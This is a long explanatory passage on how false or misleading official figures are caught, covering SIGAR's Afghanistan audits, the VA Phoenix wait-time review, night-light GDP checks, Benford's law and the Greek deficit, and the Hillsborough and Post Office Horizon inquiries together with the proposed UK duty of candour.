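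In September 2013 Milley, then serving in Kabul, told reporters that the Afghan army and police were very effective in combat every single day. They were fighting alongside a large American force at the time. Their collapse after it left shows how much they had depended on American help, but it cannot show that he was wrong. Congress most needed to know about that dependence, because it was paying for an army that could stand alone. In the interviews, American trainers had described units with many deserters and commanders who drew pay for tens of thousands of soldiers who did not exist. None expected the Afghan forces to defeat the Taliban alone.

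In its final report, published in December 2025, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) put total reconstruction appropriations at $148.2 billion, about $144.7 billion of which Congress had approved by mid-2021. It said years of confident claims of progress had concealed how fragile the Afghan government was. It also found that US agencies had rarely done enough monitoring to understand what their programmes achieved. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that success, as the US government had defined it, may never have been possible.

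The office closed on January 31, 2026, under a law Congress had passed to close it, and its website went offline. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, posted a copy of the final report and a collection of interviews, which it introduces in *The SIGAR Project*. Public access to the office's findings, including for later legislators, therefore depended partly on another institution's decision to host them.

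### Why the warnings changed so little

Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025) observed that warnings from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) had gone largely unheeded. SIGAR had considerably more success with individual cases. Its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions, and it credited its work with about $4.6 billion in actual and potential savings. But those savings equal only 3% of the money appropriated for reconstruction, and SIGAR identified at least $26 billion of waste.

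Timing is part of the explanation, because spending peaked between 2009 and 2012, when the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) was new. By the end of 2014, Congress had appropriated $104 billion, or 70% of the eventual total, and SIGAR had not yet published its first Lessons Learned reports. Audits can stop later payments, but they can seldom recover money that contractors have already spent.

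Members of Congress also had their own reasons to keep paying. One aid official told SIGAR that legislators asked every year why the agencies were not doing their jobs, then gave them at least as much money as before. Another interviewee recalled that the White House budget office proposed cuts between 2005 and 2007 because earlier funds remained unspent, but other officials rejected them for fear of the political signal they would send. Spending had become a way to show commitment, and evidence that a programme was failing could be used to argue for giving it more money. Incentives inside the agencies were similar. An Army officer said that his unit got credit for spending money but not for saving it.

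SIGAR's mandate may also have contributed. It was meant to make reconstruction more efficient and prevent waste and fraud, so it usually found fault with a particular programme and recommended a fix. An agency could accept hundreds of these recommendations without asking whether the whole effort could succeed. In its final report, SIGAR warned against assuming that better methods can make up for a flawed premise. Fixes were also harder to sustain because American officials commonly served for a year or less. One official told SIGAR that the United States had fought 14 one-year engagements rather than one lasting 14 years.

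Legislators who believed every warning still faced a hard choice. Thomas cites the argument that leaving Afghanistan would also do serious harm, and that better information about the war's failures would not have changed this. When the Afghanistan Papers appeared, most of the members of Congress who responded publicly repeated earlier calls to bring the troops home. Nine months before the Post published the papers, Senators Tom Udall and Rand Paul had introduced a resolution to withdraw within a year of its passage. The documents strengthened the case for withdrawal but won over few of its opponents. Similarly, Congress did not cut off money for American combat in Vietnam until 1973, more than five years after Tet and after the last combat troops had gone home.

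In Kabul, Crowley noticed that officers could report problems small enough for headquarters to fix with a directive, such as armoured vehicles running over children, but nobody welcomed doubts about whether the Afghan government was willing or able to govern. Much of SIGAR's experience fits the same pattern. Prosecutors could act on a bribe and an agency could cancel a bad contract, but no official had the job of responding to a finding that the strategy was failing, because that was up to Congress and the president. In 2020, after more than a decade of quarterly reports, Thomas was still suggesting that Congress ask how, if at all, it used the reports it required.

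## How do auditors and statisticians catch false official figures?

When the military command in Afghanistan stopped assessing which districts the government controlled, SIGAR could do little about it. An auditor who has a number but doubts it can sometimes recalculate it from the underlying records. The auditor can sometimes also compare it with a measurement that the number's author does not control, as engineers did when they drove Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road, and as researchers did when they rechecked factory emissions in the Indian state of Gujarat. Even if an auditor has only the published figures, the digits may show signs that somebody made the figures up.

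### Rebuilding the waiting times in Phoenix

In 2013, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, wanted new patients to get a primary care appointment within 14 days. Sharon Helman, who directed the VA's hospital and clinics in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote in her self-assessment that 50% of new patients were getting one in that time, up from 32% a year earlier. She received a raise and an $8,495 award because of her rating, but the VA later took both back.

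After complaints to its hotline, the VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a review in December 2013. Its auditors asked Phoenix officials for the data behind Helman's appraisal, which covered 12,341 primary care appointments that new patients had completed in fiscal year 2013. VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) explains that the auditors divided these appointments into eight groups, based on whether the appointment fell in August, whether the veteran had been on the official waiting list, and whether another part of the hospital had referred the veteran. They then drew a random sample of 226 appointments.

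Of these, 107 came from August, the month Helman's 50% figure was based on. August accounted for 11% of the year's appointments but 47% of the sample, so the auditors had to weight the results. On average, each August record represented about 13 appointments and each of the others about 92.

For the interim report *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (May 2014), auditors at the VA Office of Inspector General searched the records for the earliest sign that each veteran in their sample had wanted care, and counted the days from there to the appointment. They found that the 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days, compared with 24 days according to the VA's national data.

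The final report that August compared two of Helman's claims with estimates from the samples. The estimate for all patients came from a separate sample of 80 of the 26,382 appointments.

| Measure | Helman's claim | Auditors' estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days (August 2013) | 50% | 16% | 8.3–24.0% |
| All primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted (June–August 2013) | 86% | 59% | 49.5–68.0% |

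Both claims lie far outside the intervals, so chance in drawing the samples is very unlikely to explain the discrepancy. But the reconstruction left out veterans who had never got an appointment, and at least a quarter of the 226 had received some care in Phoenix while they waited, for example in the emergency department.

### How the delay stayed out of the data

The VA could produce the 24-day average without anyone falsifying a date, because it started counting a new patient's wait only when a clerk created the appointment or, if none were free, added the veteran to the official electronic waiting list. Suppose a veteran phones on March 1 and a clerk prints out the request and puts it in a drawer. On June 1 another clerk finds it and books an appointment for June 13. The VA's system would record a 12-day wait, although the veteran had waited 104 days.

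In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list. The auditors eventually found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. About 1,800 of them appeared in a computer report of newly enrolled veterans that the scheduling staff did not use, and the names of about 600 were on printouts. Because printouts contained personal information, staff routinely destroyed them after entering the names, so the auditors could not work out how long earlier callers had waited or confirm that they had all been given appointments.

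For established patients, who already had a doctor there, the count started on the date the patient wanted to be seen, which was easier to manipulate. The auditors asked 40 schedulers and supervisors about this "desired date", and 30 said they based it on when an appointment was available, which made the recorded wait zero. Eleven staff said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.

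The measure could also get worse when scheduling improved. In February 2014 the hospital's chief of primary care, Christopher Burke, explained to a superior why the share of new patients seen within 14 days had fallen from 50% to 35%. He said clerks had become more efficient at booking people from the waiting list, so more of the long waits were appearing in the figures. He had asked whether clerks had orders not to book appointments more than 14 days ahead and had been told no. His best guess was poor management. When a doctor at another VA hospital asked the next month how Phoenix had cut its wait for new patients from 238 days to 7, Burke asked a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

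### What the sample could not show

The 226 records could show that the reported waits were wrong, but not who knew it. Evidence of who knew came from emails and interviews. In July 2013, an analyst objected to the hospital's announcement of "extraordinary" progress because veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks before anyone created their appointments. Someone later forwarded that email to Helman. She also received the report of a July ethics meeting, which concluded that the announcement had left out important information. This is good evidence that she had been warned, but it does not show that she ordered anyone to falsify a record. Examining individuals' conduct takes much more work. VA OIG (2017) conducted 292 interviews and reviewed about 1,035,000 emails for a later investigation.

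Some suspicious patterns had innocent explanations. National data showed fewer than 300 people on the Phoenix waiting list when there were about 1,400, and VA staff traced the difference to a data-entry fault. Employees also reported that the names of dead veterans reappeared on the list after being removed, and one suspected co-workers of changing the records. The scheduling software could log such changes, but logging had been switched off. The auditors had it turned on, and in all seven cases they could then check, an automatic routine had restored the name because nobody had entered a date of death in the veteran's main record. They could not rule out earlier tampering, because it would not have been logged.

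Insiders were essential to the review. The main complainants were Samuel Foote, a retired Phoenix doctor, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of the hospital's clinics. Mitchell handed over 69 enrolment applications that the hospital had left unprocessed for more than six months. A scheduler supplied about 200 printouts that a co-worker had found in a drawer, where an auditor checking only the official list would have had no reason to look.

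The auditors still had to check what insiders told them. One whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments, but gave no list of names. The auditors found 40 veterans who had died while on the official list, then widened the search to 3,409 patients. They identified 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, and said they could not conclusively attribute the deaths to the delays.

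The inspector general had already published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. Its 2008 investigation of Phoenix had found that altering appointments to hide long waits was accepted practice there. The VA had disputed several of these earlier findings. This time the secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after the interim report, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs Medical Facilities*.

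### Measuring growth from space

The Phoenix auditors had a legal right to the hospital's files. Outsiders have no similar right to the records behind an autocratic government's economic statistics, but satellites can measure how brightly the country is lit at night. This light generally increases as an economy grows, and it is much harder to fake than a number in a report.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the two. He wanted to know whether the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported gross domestic product (GDP) in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, his regression is:

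ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country effect + year effect + error

Because GDP and light are in logarithms, *a* is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1%. If the autocracy score runs from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the least free, the elasticity is *a* in the freest and *a* + *c* in the least free. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as how brightly they light their streets, and the year effect removes changes that affect all countries at once, such as a new satellite.

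If all governments reported equally honestly and light tracked growth the same way everywhere, *c* would be zero. Martinez found it was positive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *a* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.105. Then when light grows by 10%, the freest country reports growth of about 3% and the least free about 4%. The ratio of the two elasticities, 0.405 ÷ 0.30, is 1.35.

That ratio matches his main estimate, which is that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35% of the true rate. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarizes the study, which covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. After 20 years at these rates, the economy would have grown by 49%, but the government would be reporting 70%.

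### Is it manipulation?

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without manipulation, the link between light and GDP would not vary with how democratic a country is. It could vary anyway if autocracies grow through industries that give off less light, extend their electricity networks at a different pace, or have less competent statistical offices that make honest mistakes.

In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez tested these explanations and others, and none of them accounted for the gap. His more persuasive evidence is that the gap grows when governments have more to gain from exaggerating. It was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among countries that had received aid from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the gap appeared only after their income passed the limit for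 receiving aid. Until then, a government that exaggerated its country's income risked losing the aid.

The gap also depended on who else could check the figures. It appeared in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys help to verify. Real differences in how economies grow could produce the same pattern by coincidence, but that would be surprising.

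The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence. The earlier version of Martinez's paper, which covered 179 countries and used data only up to 2008, put it at 15% to 30% in the most autocratic regimes. Allowing the link between light and GDP to differ by country produces considerably smaller estimates of manipulation. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that the measured elasticity also depends on the size of the areas compared. In Indonesia it rises towards one when researchers move from districts to whole provinces, although the underlying reports are the same. Martinez, however, checked whether the spatial concentration of activity explained his result and found that it did not.

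The study cannot show that a particular country falsified its figures, because it estimates an average. Researchers using the same kind of data can also reach opposite conclusions about one economy. In Martinez's earlier version, China's reported growth from 1992 to 2008 implied an economy more than 3.3 times its original size, and his correction reduced that to slightly under 2.5 times. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) also used night lights, but concluded in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* that the country's growth may be higher than reported.

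Satellite measurements of night-time light cannot show where in a reporting chain the exaggeration began. Martinez cites evidence that provincial officials in China inflate the growth they report to the national government. The measurements would be the same whether a finance minister added up those figures in good faith or invented the total.

Nobody knows how often the method would wrongly flag an honest government, because measuring this would require a list of autocracies known to report accurately. Researchers can more easily test whether it detects known falsification, though such a test doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), which compares cities' reported GDP with the light they emit, includes a check against documented cases of local falsification.

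### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, far more begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford, after whom it is named, later rediscovered it. Benford's law gives the probability that a number's first digit is *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the expected share of figures whose first digit is 1 is log₁₀(2), or 30.1%. For 9, it is log₁₀(10/9), or 4.6%. Steady growth shows why. A budget that starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year takes about 14 years to reach 200, and its first digit is 1 the whole time. It takes about two years to grow from 900 to 1,000. Growing from 100 to 1,000 takes about 47 years, so the first digit is 1 for 14.2 ÷ 47.2, or 30.1%, of that time.

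People who invent numbers often don't reproduce the pattern of first digits that Benford's law predicts. Suppose an auditor examines 200 figures and finds that 42 begin with 1. Benford's law predicts about 60, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.301 × 0.699), or about 6.5, so the count is 2.8 standard deviations too low. If the figures followed the law, only about 0.5% of such sets would miss by at least that much in either direction. To test all nine digits together, statisticians take the gap between each digit's actual and predicted count, square it, divide it by the predicted count and add up the results.

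This calculation gives the false-alarm rate only for honest figures that follow Benford's law, and many honest figures do not. The heights of adults in centimetres, for example, nearly all begin with 1. A rule can also distort the digits without anyone cheating. If a company requires receipts only for expenses above £20, its staff may choose to spend £18 or £19.

The test can also miss fraud. Crossing Wall Street's *Benford's Law and Greece* quotes the economist Tim Harford, who notes that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, reported monthly returns that were compatible with Benford's law. Someone who knows about the test can make up numbers that pass it, and changing only one important total will barely affect the digits of the rest.

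European Union (EU) rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP, which gives member states a reason to understate them. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011) tested whether the data that member states had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, followed Benford's law. Among euro countries, Greece's data deviated most from the law.

Greece's having the largest deviation in the EU does not prove that the test works, because the Greek scandal was already public when the paper appeared and some country always has to have the largest deviation. An auditor who flags every result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time has a 75% chance of flagging at least one of 27 honest countries (1 − 0.95²⁷). According to Harford, Romania, Latvia and Belgium had the next-largest deviations. None of them has had a deficit scandal on the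 scale of Greece's, which could mean that the test raised false alarms or that nobody has found the manipulation.

A follow-up study, *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014), compared deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. In 26 of 27 EU countries, the social security statistics fitted Benford's law considerably better. The researchers concluded that misreporting of deficits was widespread and that the law was effective at identifying it. But deficit data might fit less well for innocent reasons, such as the kinds of totals they contain. The comparison is also little help in deciding which government to investigate, because nearly all of them fail it.

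### The Greek deficit

In the spring of 2009 the Greek government told Eurostat that it expected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. Harford (2011) recounts in *Look out for No. 1* that, after a change of government in October, the new prime minister announced that the figure was more like 12.5%. The estimate rose to 13.6% in April 2010 and to 15.4% in November.

Some of the increase had causes other than deception. The 3.7% was a forecast, and Greece was in a recession that reduced tax revenue. Part of the last revision came from adding several loss-making state-owned companies that Greece had left out of the government's accounts. EU accounting rules count a state-owned company as part of the government if its sales cover less than half of its costs. Other costs, including large unpaid hospital bills, were missing even though the paperwork existed. In January 2010 the European Commission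 reported that Greece's arrangements had left its fiscal statistics open to political pressure and electoral cycles.

Eurostat had doubted Greek figures for years. In 2004 it established that Greece's deficits had been above the 3% limit in the years when the country was qualifying for the euro. But Eurostat mostly had to work with what national statisticians sent it. It could question them, visit them to discuss their methods and publish a formal reservation about their data, which it did repeatedly. It had no general right to inspect the accounts behind the national totals, such as those of a ministry or a hospital. The Commission sought stronger auditing powers after 2004, but member governments agreed only to a limited version. They gave Eurostat much wider access to public bodies' accounts in July 2010, after Greece had needed a rescue loan.

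Access to the hospital bills and company accounts mattered more than a better statistical test would have. Eurostat could see that the Greek figures were implausible, and an analyst using Benford's law might have seen it too, but neither could have calculated the 15.4% figure without those records.

Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist who had taken over Greece's statistical office that August, was responsible for the November figure. Eurostat accepted it without reservation. In 2013 Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou and two colleagues with inflating the deficit, arguing that they had given Greece's lenders an excuse for harsher austerity. Courts dismissed the charge more than once, but it was reopened.

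In 2017 an Athens court convicted Georgiou of a different offence, breach of duty, for sending the figures to Eurostat without first letting his agency's board vote on them. He received a two-year suspended sentence, which Greece's Supreme Court upheld in 2018. European standards give the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for such decisions so that deficit figures are not decided by vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial, because the Supreme Court had not explained why it ignored his request to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

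## What do public inquiries find that earlier checks missed?

Eurostat questioned Greek statisticians for years but could not inspect hospitals' accounts. A British public inquiry usually starts later than an audit, often after a long campaign by victims, but it can collect records from every organisation involved and question the people who wrote them. Police forces, courts and ministers had all looked into the Hillsborough stadium disaster and the Post Office's accounting software, some more than once, before anyone assembled the full record.

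### How a statutory inquiry works

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can set up an inquiry when particular events have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister appoints a chair, usually a serving or retired judge, and consults the chair before setting the terms of reference, which define what the inquiry will investigate. The chair has no powers outside those terms. If the terms covered only how a railway maintained its signals, the chair could not investigate what the railway had told the ministry about them.

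The inquiry's staff then write to organisations and individuals to ask for documents and signed statements. Most people comply. If someone refuses, the chair can issue a formal notice, and disobeying it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. So is deliberately hiding, altering or destroying relevant evidence. But the chair cannot demand anything that a witness could withhold from a civil court, so confidential legal advice usually stays secret unless the client agrees to release it.

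Next, the inquiry holds public hearings, where its own barristers ask most of the questions and witnesses usually answer under oath. People and organisations with a significant interest, such as bereaved families, see the evidence beforehand and can suggest questions. Because the inquiry already has the documents, if a witness denies having seen a warning, a barrister can show her the email in which she replied to it.

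Before the report can significantly criticise anyone, the chair must send that person a warning letter and give them a reasonable chance to respond. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (obiterj, 2025) quotes the inquiry's own explanation of this stage, which lawyers still call Maxwellisation. The chair then sends the report to the minister, who must publish it, although either of them can hold back parts, for example to protect national security. The report cannot find anyone guilty of a crime or award damages (Ministry of Justice, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026), and prosecutors who want to use its findings have to build their own case.

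Ministers can also set up an inquiry without using the Act. Such an inquiry may be quicker and more informal, but it has no power to compel anyone. The Hillsborough Independent Panel, which the government established in 2009, held no public hearings and questioned no witnesses under oath. It oversaw the release of documents that public bodies had agreed to hand over, and reported on what the documents added to public understanding.

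### Hillsborough

On April 15, 1989, Liverpool were playing Nottingham Forest in a football cup semi-final at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield. More than 2,000 Liverpool supporters poured into a standing section behind one goal, and 97 people died as a result of the crush (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). David Duckenfield, the police commander, had ordered his officers to open an exit gate to relieve the pressure outside. While people were still dying, he told football officials that supporters had forced it open.

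Lord Justice Taylor, who led the first inquiry into the Hillsborough disaster, took less than four months to reject the claim that drunken supporters had caused it. He blamed it mainly on a failure of police control. But later proceedings did not build on his findings as the families expected, and none established what the police had done with their own evidence.

| Proceeding | Result | What it left unsettled |
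|---|---|---|
| Taylor's inquiry, 1989–90 | Failure of police control was the main cause | How the police had edited their statements |
| First inquests, 1990–91 | Accidental death | Whether anyone could have been saved after 3.15 p.m. |
| Lord Justice Stuart-Smith's review, 1997–98 | No grounds for a new inquiry | Whether the edits formed a pattern |
| Private prosecution of two police commanders, 2000 | One acquitted, no verdict on Duckenfield | Everything except the two men's conduct on the day |

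Each of these proceedings addressed a narrower question than the one the families were asking. The coroner at the first inquests refused to hear evidence about events after 3.15 p.m. because he believed that everyone who died had suffered fatal injuries by then. This excluded the emergency response from the inquests. Stuart-Smith knew that police statements had been changed, but he did not think the changes justified reopening the case.

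The Hillsborough Independent Panel could examine the changes to police statements as a set because the police files contained earlier and later versions of the same statements. After the 1989 disaster, South Yorkshire Police told officers to write their recollections on plain paper instead of in their official notebooks. The force's solicitors read these accounts and suggested changes, a team of officers arranged the changes, and the revised statements went to the investigators working for Lord Justice Taylor's inquiry. The panel compared the versions and, in its 2012 report, identified 164 statements with substantial amendments. In 116 of them, the changes removed or altered comments unfavourable to the police, such as complaints about poor leadership.

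The solicitors had an innocent explanation for some of the edits. Officers had written down feelings and opinions as well as facts, and lawyers preparing witness statements often remove opinions. A single edited statement is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up. It is much harder to explain why 71% of the substantially amended statements had lost or changed something unfavourable to the force that edited them. Even so, the comparison could not establish what any particular officer or solicitor intended.

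The panel also commissioned a review of the medical records, which found that 41 of the dead might have survived with better treatment. This invalidated the reasoning behind the coroner's 3.15 p.m. limit. The High Court quashed the original verdicts within months, and in 2016 a new jury concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Duckenfield admitted at those inquests that he had lied about the gate. The panel could not have obtained that admission, because it had no way to cross-examine him.

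No court has convicted anyone over the altered statements. In 2021 two retired police officers and a former solicitor for the force stood trial, accused of perverting the course of justice. The judge stopped the case because the officers had prepared the statements for Taylor's inquiry, which he ruled was not a court or any other part of the "course of public justice". Giving edited evidence to an inquiry of that kind was not that offence, whatever the defendants had intended, so he did not have to decide whether the editing was honest.

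### What the Post Office told ministers

The Post Office belongs to the British government, but most of its branches are run by self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built and maintained by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay it, and it prosecuted many who could not explain the shortfall. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

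Criminal trials were a weaker check on the software than they should have been, even though defendants had every reason to challenge it. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu held the error logs, and sub-postmasters did not know what to ask for. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

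By 2010 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates were complaining to ministers about Horizon. The ministers asked the Post Office, which said it had confidence in the system, and they passed on that answer. That August a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report listing the reasons for this confidence. He later testified that his managing director had asked only for the positive reasons. His report also argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and any sign of doubt could halt its prosecutions.

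Only weeks later, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that was producing false balances at about 40 branches. Their notes recorded a concern that continuing legal cases could be affected if more people knew about it. One fix they considered was for Fujitsu to change the branches' figures itself, which they thought might lead to accusations of tampering.

Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. Their interim report in July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasised the second finding, and the minister, Jo Swinson, repeated it to the House of Commons. A week after the report, Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, advised that the Fujitsu engineer the Post Office had relied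 on as an expert witness had known about bugs and had not told the courts. Clarke considered the engineer's credibility destroyed. Swinson testified years later that nobody had told her about this.

In February 2015 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, told a committee of MPs that the company had so far found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. A few days before the hearing she had emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could access Horizon remotely. She wrote that she wanted the true answer, but that she hoped it would be no and needed to be able to say so. Deloitte, the accounting firm, had already told the company in 2014 that Fujitsu staff with the right permissions could alter branch data. Later in 2015 the Post Office still said publicly that this was impossible.

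In 2015 another minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look, but this attempt failed too. Parker commissioned a review from Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, who recommended more work on several points, including Fujitsu's access to branch accounts. In 2016 Parker sent the minister a summary but not the review itself, which he said lawyers had advised him to keep confidential. The board did not see the review either.

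Information passed from Fujitsu's engineers to the Post Office's managers and lawyers, then to a small team of officials, and then to a minister, who answered to Parliament. A government official also sat on the Post Office's board from 2012. Ministers kept asking the same company whether its system worked, so further questions gave them little information from other sources.

### How the evidence came out

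The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system no longer had to rely on the Post Office's own account after Bates and 554 other claimants sued. The High Court made the Post Office and Fujitsu produce error records that earlier defendants had never seen, and computer experts for both sides analysed them. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had changed branch data remotely, and the Post Office conceded that its earlier denials had been wrong. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, held that the first version of Horizon "was not remotely robust".

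The judge had to decide whether the software was reliable, and could do so without finding out what each executive knew. Clarke's advice was not disclosed in the civil case because it was confidential legal advice. It emerged in November 2020, during former sub-postmasters' appeals against their convictions, because prosecutors must disclose material that might help a defendant. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions the following April.

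Ministers set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in September 2020 under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, but did not give it statutory powers until June 2021. The Post Office also agreed to release its legal advice to the inquiry, which those powers could not have forced it to do. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report* reports 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents.

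The inquiry had the emails, legal advice and witnesses in one place, so barristers could compare an assurance with what the company had already received and ask the person who wrote it about the difference. For example, Ismay's report, read alone, could have been written by a sincere optimist. Only his testimony about his instructions explained why it had no section on the reasons for doubt. Many witnesses said they could not remember, which made their testimony less useful. Old emails also look more damning to a reader who knows what happened later.

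The power to compel evidence did not guarantee that the inquiry received all of it. In July 2023 Williams had to postpone the Fujitsu engineer's testimony because the Post Office had just found thousands more documents that might be relevant. He said he would back later requests with formal notices and the threat of criminal penalties.

Williams published the first volume of his findings in July 2025. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), it covers compensation and the effects on victims, while the inquiry's other subjects include what senior executives knew and how government departments oversaw the company. In the first volume, however, Williams was already satisfied that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood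 Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

That wording leaves open whether any particular employee lied, although an employee who had never read the evidence could still have given misleading reassurance. The finding does not establish which employees knew what, or when, so it cannot show whether Vennells believed what she told MPs in 2015.

### The proposed duty of candour

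The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which its supporters call the Hillsborough Law, is meant to make such evidence easier to get. The government introduced it in September 2025. Its central provision is a duty of candour, a legal duty to volunteer relevant information to an investigation, even if it is damaging.

The Ministry of Justice describes how the duty would work in the version that left the Commons in July 2026. Public bodies and officials who learned of an inquiry would soon have to tell it if they had reason to think their actions or information might be relevant. The chair would then send them a written direction, and they would have to provide relevant material, point out anything likely to be especially significant and correct errors in what they had already supplied. They could not favour their own position or anyone else's. A public body would normally also have to state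 its position on the events at the start, and its chief executive would be personally responsible for taking all reasonable steps to make it comply.

An organisation can currently answer an inquiry's request for documents by sending 100,000 of them, with the damaging one somewhere in the middle. The bill would also require it to point out significant material, including that document.

Anyone who broke the duty in order to obstruct an investigation could go to prison for up to two years, as could anyone who had received a direction and was reckless about obstructing the investigation. The duty would cover inquests. It would also cover inquiries that ministers set up without using the 2005 Act, provided that they ordered a report for publication and confirmed that the events were of public concern. That would close much of the legal gap that ended the Hillsborough trial in 2021. The duty would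 also apply to private companies that had health and safety responsibilities connected with an incident, or that had supplied a public body, under a direct contract, with a service that significantly affected the public. The notes give the example of a software supplier in a case like Horizon.

The duty of candour applies only when there is an inquiry or investigation, so it would not have made the Post Office answer ministers' letters fully in 2010. For ordinary work, the bill relies on codes of ethics. Every public authority would have to adopt a code that requires candour, but each would set its own penalties for breaking it.

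### A crime of misleading the public

The bill would also make it an offence for a public authority or official to mislead the public, with a maximum sentence of two years. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant intended to mislead the public or was reckless about doing so, and knew or ought to have known that the act was seriously improper. An act could count as seriously improper only if it met three conditions:

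- It involved significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern.
- It caused or contributed to harm, or could have done so.
- It departed significantly from the proper exercise of the person's functions.

A court would still have to decide whether a reasonable person would call the conduct seriously improper in all the circumstances. The Ministry of Justice says that an unprepared remark in a political interview should be treated differently from a formal departmental statement, and that a junior employee following a manager's orders is less likely to have committed the offence.

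Journalism by recognised news publishers is exempt. A defendant would also have a defence if the act was necessary for the work of an intelligence service or of armed forces on active service, or if they had another reasonable excuse.

Suppose the railway operator from the first section were a public authority, and faulty signals had put passengers in danger. A chief executive who announced that every signal had passed, knowing that 20 had failed, might well be guilty. One who announced only that 180 had passed might also be guilty, if the jury thought the omission dishonest. One who never opened the inspectors' sheets and sincerely believed the signals were fine would almost certainly be innocent, because the offence requires dishonesty. The offence is therefore much narrower than misleading reassurance, and prosecutors would need evidence of an author's state of mind, which has been very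 hard to find in the cases so far.

The offence covers misleading "the public", which means people in the United Kingdom or a section of them. A false briefing given privately to a minister would not be enough on its own, though it might be if the official expected the minister to repeat it publicly. Testimony to a parliamentary committee is public, but parliamentary privilege generally prevents courts from judging what people say there. Vennells's answers to MPs in 2015 would therefore have been difficult to prosecute under this offence, even if she had known they were false.

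The offence does not cover members of either House when they act as members, although it does cover ministers when they act as ministers. Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected to the exclusion in *My QSD on Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (Jones, 2026) and asked the government to justify it. She called the offence less understood than the duty of candour but vastly more consequential.

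### The dispute over the security services

The bill stalled over how far the duty of candour should apply to the intelligence agencies. The two sides disagreed about whether an individual officer should answer to the inquiry directly or only through the head of the agency.

The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing first heard a corporate account from MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and then took evidence from individual officers in closed hearings. The chair found that the corporate account did not accurately reflect what the officers had thought about the intelligence at the time. He would not have discovered this if he had heard evidence only from the agency's leadership.

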